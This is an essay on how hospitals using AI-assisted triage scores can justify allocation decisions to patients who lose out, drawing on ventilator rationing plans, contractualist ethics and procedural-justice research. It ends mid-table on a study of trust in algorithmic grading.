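# How AI should justify triage decisions to the people who lose out

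## How triage scores rank people, and who ends up at the bottom

Triage ranks people for help when there is not enough to reach everyone in time. Nurses triage patients arriving at busy emergency departments, transplant services rank candidates for donated livers, and rescue crews triage the injured at disasters. On most days, a hospital's ranking decides only how long each person waits. In *Ethical considerations in the allocation of critical care resources*, written for Canadian emergency doctors early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Pauls, Migneault and Bakewell (2020) discuss a harder case. When patients overwhelm critical care, triage means refusing it to some people who might benefit and who would ordinarily have received it. Official plans for rationing treatment in such a disaster are called crisis standards of care.

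Someone loses out under any ranking, meaning they would have received a hospital bed or a donor liver under a different one. If that person dies, their family stands in for them.

The sickest-first rule, used in emergency rooms, gives the resource to whoever has the worst prospects without it. Another rule favours the patients most likely to survive if treated, as military triage traditionally did. A third ranks patients by how much treatment would improve their prospects, while first come, first served ignores prospects altogether. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) reviewed these and several other rules, including lotteries, in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, and concluded that no single principle was enough. They argued for dropping sickest first because it ignores how patients fare after treatment and passes over people who will be just as sick later. They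 also wanted to drop first come, first served because it favours people who hear early and travel fast, who tend to be well off. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs*, however, keeps both helping the worst-off and achieving the greatest total benefit as aims for transplants, while granting that the two often conflict.

Suppose five people need an intensive care bed and the hospital has two. The figures below are invented.

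| Patient, in order of arrival | Chance of survival without a bed | Chance of survival with a bed | Gain | Gets a bed under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 85% | 95% | 10 points | first come, first served; most likely to survive |
| Bram | 5% | 20% | 15 points | first come, first served; sickest first |
| Chloe | 30% | 80% | 50 points | most benefit gained |
| Dev | 50% | 90% | 40 points | most likely to survive; most benefit gained |
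| Esther | 10% | 45% | 35 points | sickest first |

Each of the five patients gets a bed under at least one rule and goes without under at least two. Sickest first and most likely to survive give the beds to entirely different pairs, but the expected number of survivors, found by adding up the five chances, is 2.3 under both. It is higher under most benefit gained, at 2.7, and lowest under first come, first served, at 2.05. A hospital that cared only about the number of survivors would therefore take Chloe and Dev. Ana would go without and would probably be fine. Esther has a more serious complaint, because a bed would have raised her chance of survival from one in ten to nearly one in two, and she lost it to Dev, who had an even chance without it.

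### Building an allocation score

Somebody has to estimate these percentages for real patients. An allocation score is a number, computed from facts about a person, that sets their place in the ranking.

The work starts with the choice of an outcome to predict, called the target variable. Death in hospital is convenient because hospitals record it. Survival at five years may matter more to the patient, but it takes five years to collect. Statisticians then fit a model to past patients whose outcomes they know. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the model forms a weighted sum of the facts about a patient,

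z = b₀ + b₁ × (age) + b₂ × (blood pressure) + …

and converts it into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Fitting means finding the weights that make the recorded deaths and survivals as probable as possible. Machine-learning models replace the weighted sum with something more flexible, often hundreds of small decision trees, but the aim is much the same.

The hospital scores each new patient, sorts the list by score and works down it until the resource runs out. The cut-off therefore depends on the supply, so the same score can get a patient a bed on Monday but not on Thursday.

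Choosing which outcome to predict and deciding how to rank people by it both involve value judgments. "There are no value-free medical criteria for allocation," Persad and colleagues wrote. For example, a patient with a high predicted risk of death goes to the top of the list under a sickest-first rule but to the bottom under a rule that favors those most likely to survive. Ranking by benefit, as the UK's Transplant Benefit Score for livers does, requires two predictions per person, one with the organ and one without it, so one of them is always about something that will not happen.

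### SOFA, and two rules that disagree

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, is the best-known score in ventilator rationing, and its grades were set without fitting them to data. Clinicians grade six systems (brain, lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys and blood clotting) from 0 to 4 and add up the grades, so the worst possible total is 24. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025), in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, point out that the original grades came from expert consensus, and that the score's designers meant it to describe organ failure, not to predict who would die. Planners adopted it for prediction anyway. Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, found 26 public state plans for adults, 15 of which recommended SOFA.

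Triage plans that use the same score can still rank patients differently. According to *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, New York's 2015 plan sorts patients into three tiers, with SOFA scores up to 7 in the first, 8 to 11 in the second and 12 or more in the third, and breaks ties by lottery. Maryland's plan gives patients one to four points by SOFA band, with fewer being better, and adds three for any condition likely to kill within a year. A patient with a SOFA score of 5 and a cancer likely to kill her within a year would be in New York's top tier, but in Maryland she would have four points, the same as someone with near-total organ failure and no such illness. Piscitello and colleagues found a similar difference between New York and neighbouring Pennsylvania.

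Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020) measured the size of such differences in *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*. They applied two prominent rules after the fact to 40,439 admissions of ventilated patients to American intensive care units in 2014 and 2015, when there was no shortage. One was New York's rule, and the other was the original version of a guideline by White and Lo, which adds points for chronic illness to points for SOFA. (New York's published version had no category for a score of exactly 7, so the researchers had to choose one.) The New York rule placed 8.9% of admissions in the lowest priority group, and the White and Lo rule placed 4.3% there. At least one rule put 4,695 admissions in the lowest group, but only 655 of these, about one in seven, were in that group under both rules (1.6% of all admissions).

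All of these patients had received a ventilator, so their outcomes are on record. Many in the lowest-priority groups survived, with 39% of New York's group and 56% of White and Lo's leaving hospital alive. The researchers had to approximate some criteria from the records, though, and pandemic patients might have fared differently.

People can also fall to the bottom after treatment has begun. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deciding who gets a ventilator (front-end triage) from deciding who keeps one (back-end triage). New York's plan calls for reassessment at 48 and 120 hours. When Wunsch and colleagues applied it, 28% of the patients who were still in intensive care at 120 hours and not already in the lowest group dropped into it.

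### AI in triage in 2026

Some systems set the ranking unless somebody steps in, while others only advise a clinician, who sets the ranking and is free to ignore the output. The Transplant Benefit Score is close to the first kind because it determines the order of the list. Most ventilator plans are somewhere in between, with a committee applying a formula that it did not choose. The tools in use in emergency departments are largely advisory, although *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Emergency Department Vertical Patient Flow Optimization* notes that some developers want to replace the nurse's urgency scale entirely.

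Nurses can come to treat a triage tool's advice as more than advice. TechTarget describes a case at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, where nurses use an advisory tool called KATE. A nurse ranked a patient as less urgent than KATE had recommended, the patient had a seizure about 20 minutes later, and the nurse concluded that the tool had been right. That is a reasonable lesson to draw from one case, but nurses are less likely to remember the times they overrode the tool and nothing happened.

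The fullest account of such a tool in daily use comes from a study by Andrew Taylor and colleagues at three emergency departments in one American health system. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), which Taylor co-wrote, restates its design and main results. The software uses age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems to predict critical illness (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery and hospital admission. If the probability of critical illness or emergency surgery passes a threshold, the software recommends level 1 or 2, the most urgent. It sorts everyone else into levels 3 to 5 by their probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds and makes the decision.

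The researchers compared the 180 days before the tool arrived at each site with the 180 days after, about 171,000 visits in all. The share of patients in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share in level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The median stay dropped from 311 minutes to 292, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other changes. Stays got shorter even though more people were ranked at the bottom, because hospitals often send low-urgency patients down a separate fast track while those in the middle wait for an ordinary bed. So the person who loses out in an emergency department may well be in level 3. These results are about patient flow, the study had no parallel control group, and Levin works for the diagnostics company Danaher.

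Much more of the research concerns prediction alone, where the usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which had data on 3.34 million patient encounters, reports an AUC for death in intensive care of 0.77 for the original SOFA score and 0.79 for the 2025 revision.

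*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies of adults in emergency departments and found that AI models predicted critical illness or deterioration with an AUC of 0.874. Conventional triage scored between 0.74 and 0.80 in the same studies. The AI models did better in all four, by 0.065 to 0.12, so the advantage is hard to attribute to chance. The size of the advantage in a new hospital is much less certain, because the reviewers' range for the AI models' AUC in a future setting runs from 0.80 to 0.92. The studies also date from 2018 to 2021, so the pooled figure describes models that are old by 2026 standards.

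Ashour and colleagues stress that good ranking does not establish better outcomes. The AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged while making every probability wrong. It also does not depend on where a hospital sets its threshold, which determines who gets seen. In the reviewers' illustrative projections, AI triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 visits but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms, each of which takes staff away from other patients. They judged only one of 14 prediction studies to be at low risk of bias, and the single randomised trial in their review tested remote triage, not a predictive model. An earlier review, *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine* (2025), found no prospective clinical study of AI triage.

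One result suggests that a nurse's judgement may not always improve accuracy. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* describes a test at seven New York hospitals, covering nearly 50,000 visits, in which a model predicted who would need admission. Combining its forecasts with those of more than 500 nurses brought no significant improvement. Predicting admission is only part of triage, though. *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice* reports observations from three Danish emergency departments, where staff negotiated a patient's priority as they went along rather than fixing it in a single classification.

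There is much less evidence on rescue. Ashour and colleagues reviewed triage only at hospital entrances, in clinics and over the telephone, so their figures cannot show how well a model would choose whom to dig out of a collapsed building first.

The tool that Levin and colleagues describe also gives the nurse a short, plain-language account of which facts about the patient led to its recommendation. An explanation is an account of how a decision came about, such as that Esther's predicted gain was 35 points and Dev's was 40. Justifying the decision to Esther, whom it harms, means giving her reasons why it was right, or at least permissible. Someone would have to tell her why a difference of five points should settle who got the bed.

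## What reasons a person who loses out is owed

After Esther loses the bed to Dev, the hospital could truthfully tell her that a committee approved the formula, the software worked properly, and the model has a good record elsewhere. She could accept all of this and still ask why Dev got the bed, because these facts defend the system without addressing either patient's claim to the bed. A justification to Esther has to start from her claim and show what outweighed it.

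A complete account of how a ranking works may not help the person who loses out. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes a hypothetical formula for allocating organs. The formula is simple and public and weighs all the right factors, but it also marks patients down for driving a red sports car. A driver who dropped down the list would understand exactly why, and would be right to be furious. Philosophers of action separate motivating reasons, which are whatever moved someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of acting that way. The driver knows why the formula lowered his rank, but nobody can give him a normative reason for lowering it.

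### One ventilator and two patients

Suppose Farid and Greta both need the last ventilator and will die without it. With it, Farid has a 40% chance of surviving and Greta has a 60% chance. The hospital gives it to Greta, and Farid dies.

The aggregate answer to Farid's family is that the rule saves the most lives. If a hospital faced this choice 100 times, it could expect 60 survivors by always treating the patient with the better chance, and 40 by always treating the other. This is a serious reason, because the 20 extra survivors have as much to lose as Farid had. But it is easier to give to a health minister than to Farid, because it treats his death only as part of a good total. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis on the problem with such totals. If two people in a room each have a toothache, there may be twice as much pain in the room, but nobody there feels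 twice the pain.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a different test, which he calls contractualism. An act is permissible if it fits principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, people may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and they must compare their objection with those other individuals would have to the alternatives. If every alternative would put a heavier burden on somebody else, a reasonable person withdraws the objection.

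Under the hospital's rule, Farid loses a 40% chance of living. Under a rule that favoured him, Greta would lose a 60% chance. Her objection is stronger, so the hospital's rule stands, and reaching this conclusion doesn't require adding one person's loss to another's. Her objection would also be stronger if the hospital tossed a coin, because that would raise his chance by 20 percentage points and lower hers by 30. Both lines of thought give Greta the ventilator, but they lead to different conversations with Farid's family. On Scanlon's test, the hospital can at least give a reason that is about Farid, which is that it could have given him his chance only by taking a bigger one from someone else.

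The two answers can also lead to different decisions. Rüger's example is a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Someone who adds up welfare must admit that enough headaches would outweigh Ann's life, while a contractualist compares her death with one headache at a time. Emergency departments could face a similar choice. Suppose, for illustration, that a triage tool shortened the typical stay by 16 minutes, like the one Levin and colleagues describe, but also caused one extra death. If we add up welfare, the minutes saved over enough visits would outweigh the death. A contractualist would compare the death with a single patient's 16 minutes, which would not outweigh it.

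If complaints can't be added up, a contractualist might have to toss a coin between saving one person and saving several. One patient may need a ventilator for three weeks, when three others could each recover on it in one week. If all four would otherwise die, their individual complaints are equally strong. The philosopher John Taurek posed the same problem with a lifeguard who has time to reach either five swimmers stranded on one rock or a single swimmer on another. Scanlon would let numbers break ties, arguing that if the lifeguard treats five against one exactly like one against one, the extra swimmers can each complain that they might as well not have been there. Critics such as Michael Otsuka doubt that this avoids adding people up.

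Derek Parfit raised a stronger objection, using a case with no tie to break. Either one person, whom he calls Blue, lives to 70 instead of 30, or Blue and a million others all live to 35 instead of 30. Comparing people one at a time favours giving Blue the 40 years, which Parfit thought was plainly wrong. Some contractualists accept that conclusion. A hospital planner probably should not, so a workable rationing plan is likely to need to add up benefits across people to some extent, as well as compare individuals.

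Farid may also have a complaint that has nothing to do with the size of his loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a principle that assigns burdens by race with one that assigns the same burdens at random. The people burdened by the racist principle can also reject it because it treats them as counting for less. Suppose that Farid's chance was 40% because he had kidney disease, and that he had kidney disease because he could not afford treatment. The hospital would then have to explain to his family why it may count a disadvantage he did not choose against him, not just that 60 is more than 40. One possible answer is that ignoring the disease would not make him any more likely to survive.

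*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) proposes building Scanlon's test into AI systems such as chatbots and social robots. The software would evaluate an action from each person's standpoint and check whether anyone had sufficient reason to reject the principle behind it. Someone would still have to decide how much weight to give poverty or a lost year of life, and most disagreement about triage is about these weights.

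### Judging complaints before or after the event

Comparing 40 with 60 assumes that losing a smaller chance is a smaller burden. Farid's family could reply that he lost his life, which is all that Greta stood to lose. Contractualists disagree about whether a complaint's strength depends on the harm discounted by how unlikely it was at the time of the choice (the ex ante view) or on the harm that people end up suffering (the ex post view).

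Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends the ex ante view. In his main example, as Rüger sets it out, a virus will kill a million children unless a government vaccinates them. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one leg of each child. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 will die. Rüger supposes that full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The risky vaccine then has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, against 8 for the safe one. An ex post contractualist picks the safe vaccine, because some child is virtually certain to die under the risky one, and that child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick picks the risky one, and the government can then tell every child's family that "we did what was in your own best interest."

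A hospital can say something similar to Farid's family if he once had the same prospects as everybody else. Suppose that, before the epidemic, he was as likely to end up in Greta's position as in his own. Treating the patient with the better chance was then the best rule for him when the hospital adopted it, even though he later died because of it. If he and another patient needed the same treatment, that rule gave him a 30% chance of surviving (half of 60%), compared with 25% for a coin toss and 20% for always treating the patient with the worse chance.

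However, not everyone has the same prospects. A woman with severe lung disease may know years before any epidemic that she will rank below almost anyone she competes with. Frick considers a similar case, in which a vaccine is certain to fail for 1,000 children whom the doctors can already name. He rejects it, even though the alternative would leave a million children with a paralysed leg, because nobody can tell those 1,000 that it was in their interest. The reasoning that works for Farid therefore fails for many people with chronic illness or disability. Plans such as Maryland's, which add points for a condition likely to kill within a year, need to give them a different justification.

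Rüger's main objection is that the ex ante view makes too much depend on ignorance. A villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. He will either shoot at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or shoot at the other 25, leaving those hostages with lasting but fairly minor disfigurement (a welfare of 9.5 out of 10). If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist would save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage's expected welfare is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante view then implies letting the hostage in the ordinary box die, although the only difference is what people can see.

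With triage software, a hospital that never checked which patients its score ranked wrongly could keep telling everyone that the score was in their interest, because nobody could name the people it harmed. Frick's partial answer is that a policy may go ahead without identifying its victims only within "justifiable limits on the resources" for finding out. When the hospital already holds the records, finding out takes fairly little work, so not having looked is a poor excuse.

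*The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the ex post view as tenable but concedes that it seems to forbid many risky activities that most people accept. Comparing the worst outcomes also cannot separate triage rules, because somebody may die under every rule. Rüger would also count how likely each outcome is. On that version, Greta still gets the ventilator, because she would have lived with it in 60% of cases and Farid in only 40%. The ex post view still draws attention to something that averages hide. If their chances are independent, then in 16% of such cases (0.4 × 0.4) Greta dies on the ventilator and Farid would have lived on it. His family may well ask about that possibility, and the hospital should not deny it.

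The dispute matters more when a hospital holds a ventilator in reserve for patients who have not arrived. In Frick's version, a miner, Jones, will die unless the company pays for a rescue, but the same money would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 future miners. Frick saves Jones, because no other miner loses more than a two-percentage-point reduction in risk, even though the safety work would be expected to save two lives. Rüger replies that the ex post view need not abandon Jones either, because the chance of saving at least two miners is only about 60%. With 1,000 future miners, the safety work would be expected to save 20 lives, and Frick himself thinks that his theory goes too far in that case and that contractualists need other principles as well. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, likewise finds that the ex ante view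 fits many such cases but may not fit all our intuitions about them.

Several philosophers have looked for a position between the ex ante and ex post views. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only for objective risk, so that not knowing who will lose doesn't weaken them. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, counts both the harm people suffer and the risk they lived under. Scanlon first held the ex post view but has since changed his position, crediting Frick's paper. The question is still open, and it affects what a hospital owes people afterwards. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view has difficulty explaining why victims of permissible risks should get compensation. It could have the same difficulty explaining why Farid's family should get an apology or a meeting, if his complaint shrank to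 almost nothing before he fell ill. A hospital is better off with a reason that holds on both views, as the comparison with Greta does.

### When no reason will satisfy

Farid, if he is conscious, will probably not accept any of this, and his family may never accept it. But a rule fails Scanlon's test only if someone *could reasonably* reject it, so a justification can succeed without persuading the person who hears it. If that person rejects the rule out of grief or anger, this does not show that the rule is wrong.

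Under this test, the hospital also can't treat a family's acceptance as proof that its rule is justified. A family may accept an arbitrary rule because they are exhausted or because a doctor was kind to them. Babic and colleagues worry that justifications could become an "opiate for the masses" that keeps people quiet. A hospital would risk this if it judged its reasons by how few families complained.

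Thomas Nagel, writing about aid to the very poor, suggested that there may be no principle that everyone is bound to accept, because each one requires too much of somebody from that person's own point of view. Triage looks like an even clearer case, since a person may have to accept dying. The best reply is that a terrible loss is not enough for Farid to reject the rule. There must also be an alternative that does not do something as bad or worse to another person, and there is none if he and Greta are the only candidates.

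With real scores, his position is often stronger. The two rationing rules that Wunsch and colleagues compared mostly disagreed about who belonged in the lowest group. Many patients in that group could therefore point to another respectable rule that would have treated them better, and Scanlon's test may not settle which rule to use. Daniels and Sabin's accountability for reasonableness addresses this by requiring a fair process. If the real estimates were 49% and 51%, with a wide margin of error, he could also reasonably reject the claim that Greta had the better chance.

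### Whether the model has to be explainable

So far the hospital has known why Farid scored 40%. With a large neural network, it might know only that the network's predictions are usually good. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that this should not worry doctors much. *"Just" accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) summarises his argument that doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium without knowing how they worked, and that what matters is whether careful testing shows a treatment works. Demanding explanations could even make models less accurate.

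His case is stronger in triage than it first appears. Suppose that an opaque model would save 62 patients out of 100 and a readable one 60. If a hospital chose the readable model, two more people would die so that the others could have an explanation. Those two also lose out, and they have a stronger complaint than someone who is denied an explanation.

Rueda and colleagues answer that opacity damages fair procedure most when resources are scarce. A patient who takes lithium bears its risks and gets its benefits, but when a hospital refuses someone a liver, another patient benefits, and the patient refused is entitled to ask on what basis. They describe how that basis has become harder to explain. The older MELD score ranked liver patients by three blood measurements. The Transplant Benefit Score uses 28 variables, 21 about the patient and seven about the donor, though an analyst can still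 work out how much each one contributed. With the neural networks tried since, nobody can report the weight of each input, and a combination of clinical variables may stand in for ethnicity or home address even after the designers have removed both.

They do not want to ban opaque models. They think opacity matters less when a score only sets the order in which people get something that all of them will eventually receive. That is true of some waiting lists but not of an emergency department, where a long enough wait can kill. They also report evidence against their own view. In one study, people preferred accuracy to interpretability when the two conflicted over scarce treatments, and most members of two citizens' juries also preferred accuracy for kidney transplants. But they note that some medical models have been both accurate and interpretable. That may be the best reply to London, because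 a hospital should have to show that the interpretable model is less accurate before it gives up on explanations.

Prince and Savulescu argue in *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* (2025) that accuracy is necessary but not enough to justify using such a system. They think organ allocation calls for an explanation because it is a decision about values as well as facts. They are less strict about everyday emergency triage, where speed saves lives and doctors often give their reasons afterwards anyway.

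Babic and colleagues reject the choice between accuracy and explainability. They argue that people are owed a justification, and that how the model reached its output is mostly irrelevant. They imagine Tom, who is 57th in a queue of 100 for a kidney. The first 50 patients are all white, in their fifties and in poor health. The other 50, including Tom, are all Black, in their twenties and in good health. Listing the variables that moved Tom down would not help him. He needs to know whether anything could justify that ranking, and it is hard to see what could. They compare assessing a justification to hearing an appeal, in which the judges examine the reasons the trial judge gave and do not try to work out what she was thinking.

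A serious weakness of this view, often called algorithmic justifiability, is that a reason can look sound in one case even when the system treats people unfairly. Suppose that a triage system refuses ventilators to people from one district when their chance is below 50%, and to everyone else when it is below 40%. Farid, from the first district, gets a letter saying that his chance of 45% was too low. Either threshold might be defensible by itself, so he can't see the unfairness from his letter. Supporters of justifiability reply that auditors should check for inconsistency by comparing the reasons given across many cases, which they can do without examining the model's inner workings. That would reveal the two thresholds, but only if someone keeps the letters and compares them. Babic and colleagues also grant that an appeal court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe, and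 a model whose use of addresses is hidden is arguably closer to a bribed judge than to an honest one with hidden moods.

Justifiability is the better guide to what the hospital should say. But the hospital also has to check that the reasons it gives are the ones that decided the case, or it will be defending a rule it did not follow.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gave a different moral argument for explanations in 2022. She argued that people need to understand the rules institutions apply to them so that they can act on those rules and contest them. Farid, who is dying, cannot do anything to raise his score, but someone who waits months for a liver could get an out-of-date blood test repeated. Both can contest the decision, if only through relatives. Someone may have typed in the wrong kidney result or copied a diagnosis from another patient's file. A statement of principle would never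 reveal such a mistake, so the family needs to know which facts the hospital used.

### What a justification has to contain

These arguments suggest that an adequate justification would include at least the aim, the rule, the facts, why those facts count, and the uncertainty. Farid's family needs to know the aim and the rule to weigh his claim, and the facts and why they count to tell whether the rule wronged him. Leaving out the uncertainty would make the comparison with Greta look firmer than it was. Rueda and colleagues point out that even if nobody can explain the model's prediction, the hospital can still explain why it adopted the model and which ethical criteria guided the allocation. The hospital would have to keep Greta's identity private.

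| Contents | What Farid's family would learn |
|---|---|
| The aim | The hospital was trying to save as many patients as it could. |
| The rule | When two patients need the last ventilator, the one with the better chance of surviving gets it. |
| The facts used | The test results and diagnoses that produced his 40%, with their dates. |
| Why they are relevant | How each one bears on survival, and why the hospital counted his kidney disease despite the reasons he had it. |
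| What is uncertain | The 40% and the 60% are estimates from past patients. He might have lived, and the other patient might not. |
| What they can contest | A wrong entry in his record, a misuse of the rule, or the rule itself, and whom to ask about each. |

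## What makes people accept a decision that goes against them

Farid's family could receive everything in that table and still leave furious, while another family might go home reassured after twenty minutes with a kind doctor who gave no reasons. Psychologists have studied what makes the difference since the 1970s, mostly in courts and workplaces. They call their subject procedural justice, meaning the fairness of how people make a decision rather than the fairness of its result. According to Colquitt's *Organizational Justice*, hundreds of studies have shown that people's sense of fairness is distinct from their satisfaction with what they got.

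### Being heard

John Thibaut and Laurens Walker began this research with work on legal disputes, published in 1975. They distinguished process control from decision control. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) defines process control as how far people may present evidence on their own behalf before the decision, and decision control as whether they have any say in the decision itself.

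Farid's family can have process control but not decision control, because giving them a say over who gets the ventilator would also give them a say over whether Greta lives. With process control, his daughter could point out that his kidney result is three weeks old, and a doctor could repeat the test before anyone decides.

People may want to be heard because it could change the result, or because they take a hearing as a sign that the authority respects them. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, retell a case that fits the second explanation. A court dismissed a woman's traffic ticket, the best result she could have had, but she left angry because the judge had never listened to her evidence.

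In a 1990 experiment, Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested whether people value having a say only because it might influence the decision. They let some students comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, let others comment only afterwards, and gave the rest no chance to comment. Students who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who commented afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never commented. Influence can't explain that second difference, because comments made afterwards couldn't change the target.

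People also tend to accept a bad result more readily when they think the procedure was fair, which psychologists call the fair-process effect. So it may be worth meeting Farid's family even after Greta has the ventilator. But a hospital could also seem somewhat fairer by listening politely to people it had already decided to ignore.

Caiata and colleagues give people more voice than a hospital could. They study software that repeatedly picks one option affecting several people. They call its policy procedurally fair if each of N people controls 1/N of the probability of what it picks, and all of that share goes to the person's favourite option. Farid and Greta each want the ventilator, so each would have a one-half chance of getting it. Equal voice in this sense is a coin toss, which Greta could reasonably reject. In their simulations, equal voice reduced total benefit only slightly, but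 those simulations did not include cases where one person's favourite option leaves the other to die. In triage, giving people a voice probably has to mean giving them a hearing.

### Procedure matters more when the result is bad

Evidence suggests that people who lose out still care about fair treatment, so it could be useful in triage. Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed results from 45 independent samples in which researchers had looked at procedure and outcome together. Usually, procedure made the most difference to people who had done badly, and the worst reactions came from people who got a bad result through a bad procedure.

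In one experiment, Greenberg paid people fairly or unfairly for clerical work. He also varied how soundly he measured their performance and how considerately the experimenter treated them, then recorded how much money they stole. They stole the most when both the pay and the procedure were unfair. A survey of 1,100 bank employees found a similar pattern in their commitment to the bank, and the pattern also appeared in German, Dutch and Hong Kong samples.

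The size of the effect is unclear. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not pool the results because the studies measured outcomes as different as theft, trust in management and job performance. They also tabulated only studies that found the interaction on at least one main measure, so we can't tell from their 45 samples how often researchers looked for it and didn't find it.

Of the outcomes studied in this literature, losing a job is the closest to being denied a ventilator. *Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity on Victims and Survivors* (1994) reports three studies, one of people who had lost their jobs, one of employees who stayed after layoffs, and one of employees who knew they would soon have to go. People who thought the procedure unfair reacted worse the more severe the outcome seemed to them, but severity bore no relation to the reactions of those who thought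 it fair. However, both fairness and severity were measured by people's own perceptions, and someone bitter about losing a job may call the procedure unfair for that reason. Greenberg's experiment avoids this problem, though only a little pay was at stake.

Even a strong fair-process effect might not reconcile Farid's family to the decision. Brockner and Wiesenfeld report that people's satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the result was fair, while their opinion of the institution depends more on whether the procedure was fair. A family might still trust the hospital but believe it chose the wrong patient.

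A fair procedure can also make people who lose out think worse of themselves. The pattern tended to reverse when researchers asked people how they saw themselves, and Brockner's *High procedural fairness* notes the same exception in a smaller group of studies of self-esteem and similar measures. This is probably because people who lose through a fair procedure can't blame it for the result, as they could an arbitrary one, and so blame themselves. A patient whom a transplant service ranks low because drinking damaged his liver may accept the ranking and think much worse of himself for it. A hospital that measured only acceptance would count his case as a success and miss this harm.

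### Excuses, justifications and blaming the algorithm

The explanation people hear afterwards also affects how fair they think a decision was. Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005), in *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, sort explanations by whether the speaker admits harm and accepts responsibility for it. An excuse admits the harm but denies responsibility: "We had only one ventilator left." A justification accepts responsibility but disputes how bad the act was, often by appealing to a higher goal: "We had to save as many people as we could." An apology admits the harm and accepts responsibility. Psychologists therefore use "justification" more narrowly than Scanlon would, to mean something a speaker says to avoid blame, whether or not it is a good reason.

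In *To justify or excuse?*, a meta-analysis of 54 independent samples, Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003) report that explanations had strong effects. People who received them judged decisions fairer, cooperated more, and were less inclined to retaliate or withdraw. Explanations helped more after bad results than after good ones, and excuses helped more than justifications.

The researchers had expected this from a theory by Folger and Cropanzano, which holds that people judge an authority partly by asking whether it could have acted differently and whether it should have. A good excuse shows that the authority could not have acted differently, so the question of whether it should have hardly arises. An authority that offers a justification concedes that it had a choice, which invites people to argue about how it chose.

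Excuses do not always work best, though. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe a study by Conlon and Murray in which customers who had complained to companies responded better to replies that accepted responsibility than to excuses. The researchers reasoned that people who complain have already decided who is to blame. *Explanations*, a study of customers let down by service firms, found that excuses and apologies did better than justifications only when customers thought the explanation was a good one. An excuse may work best in the first conversation with a family and worst at an appeal, but nobody seems to have tested this in triage.

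People at the hospital, or at the agency that wrote its plan, chose the triage score, the outcome it predicts and the cut-off, and they decided whether a doctor may overrule it. If the hospital said that the algorithm decided, that would usually be false, or at best half true. The excuse is tempting, and the meta-analysis suggests that it would often work, at least for a while, which is a reason to be wary of it. The shortage is a better excuse because it is true, but it explains only why somebody had to go without a ventilator. To explain why that person was Farid, the hospital has to defend its rule.

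Blaming the algorithm could also backfire. In an experiment by Bobocel and colleagues, participants who imagined a manager turning down their request found him more likeable but a weaker leader when he shifted responsibility to others. In another, observers who read an inadequate excuse for a diversity policy thought it less fair than did those who read no explanation. Davidson and Friedman found that an excuse did not reduce the sense of injustice among Black respondents who read about the mistreatment of a Black victim, which they attributed partly to the respondents' own experience of injustice. Blaming the software may therefore be least effective with families who already have reason to distrust the hospital.

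### When an algorithm makes the decision

These studies concern managers and companies, but *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested explanations of an algorithm's decisions. In an online course where students graded one another's essays, software adjusted each grade for harsh, lenient or careless graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 learners to one of three notices. The first gave only the adjusted grade. The second also explained that a statistical procedure had corrected the grade for the graders' bias and accuracy. The third added the raw grades and showed how the software had adjusted them. Kizilcec then averaged each learner's answers to four questions into a trust score from 0 to 6.

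| Learner's grade | Grade only | Method explained | Method and raw grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| About as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

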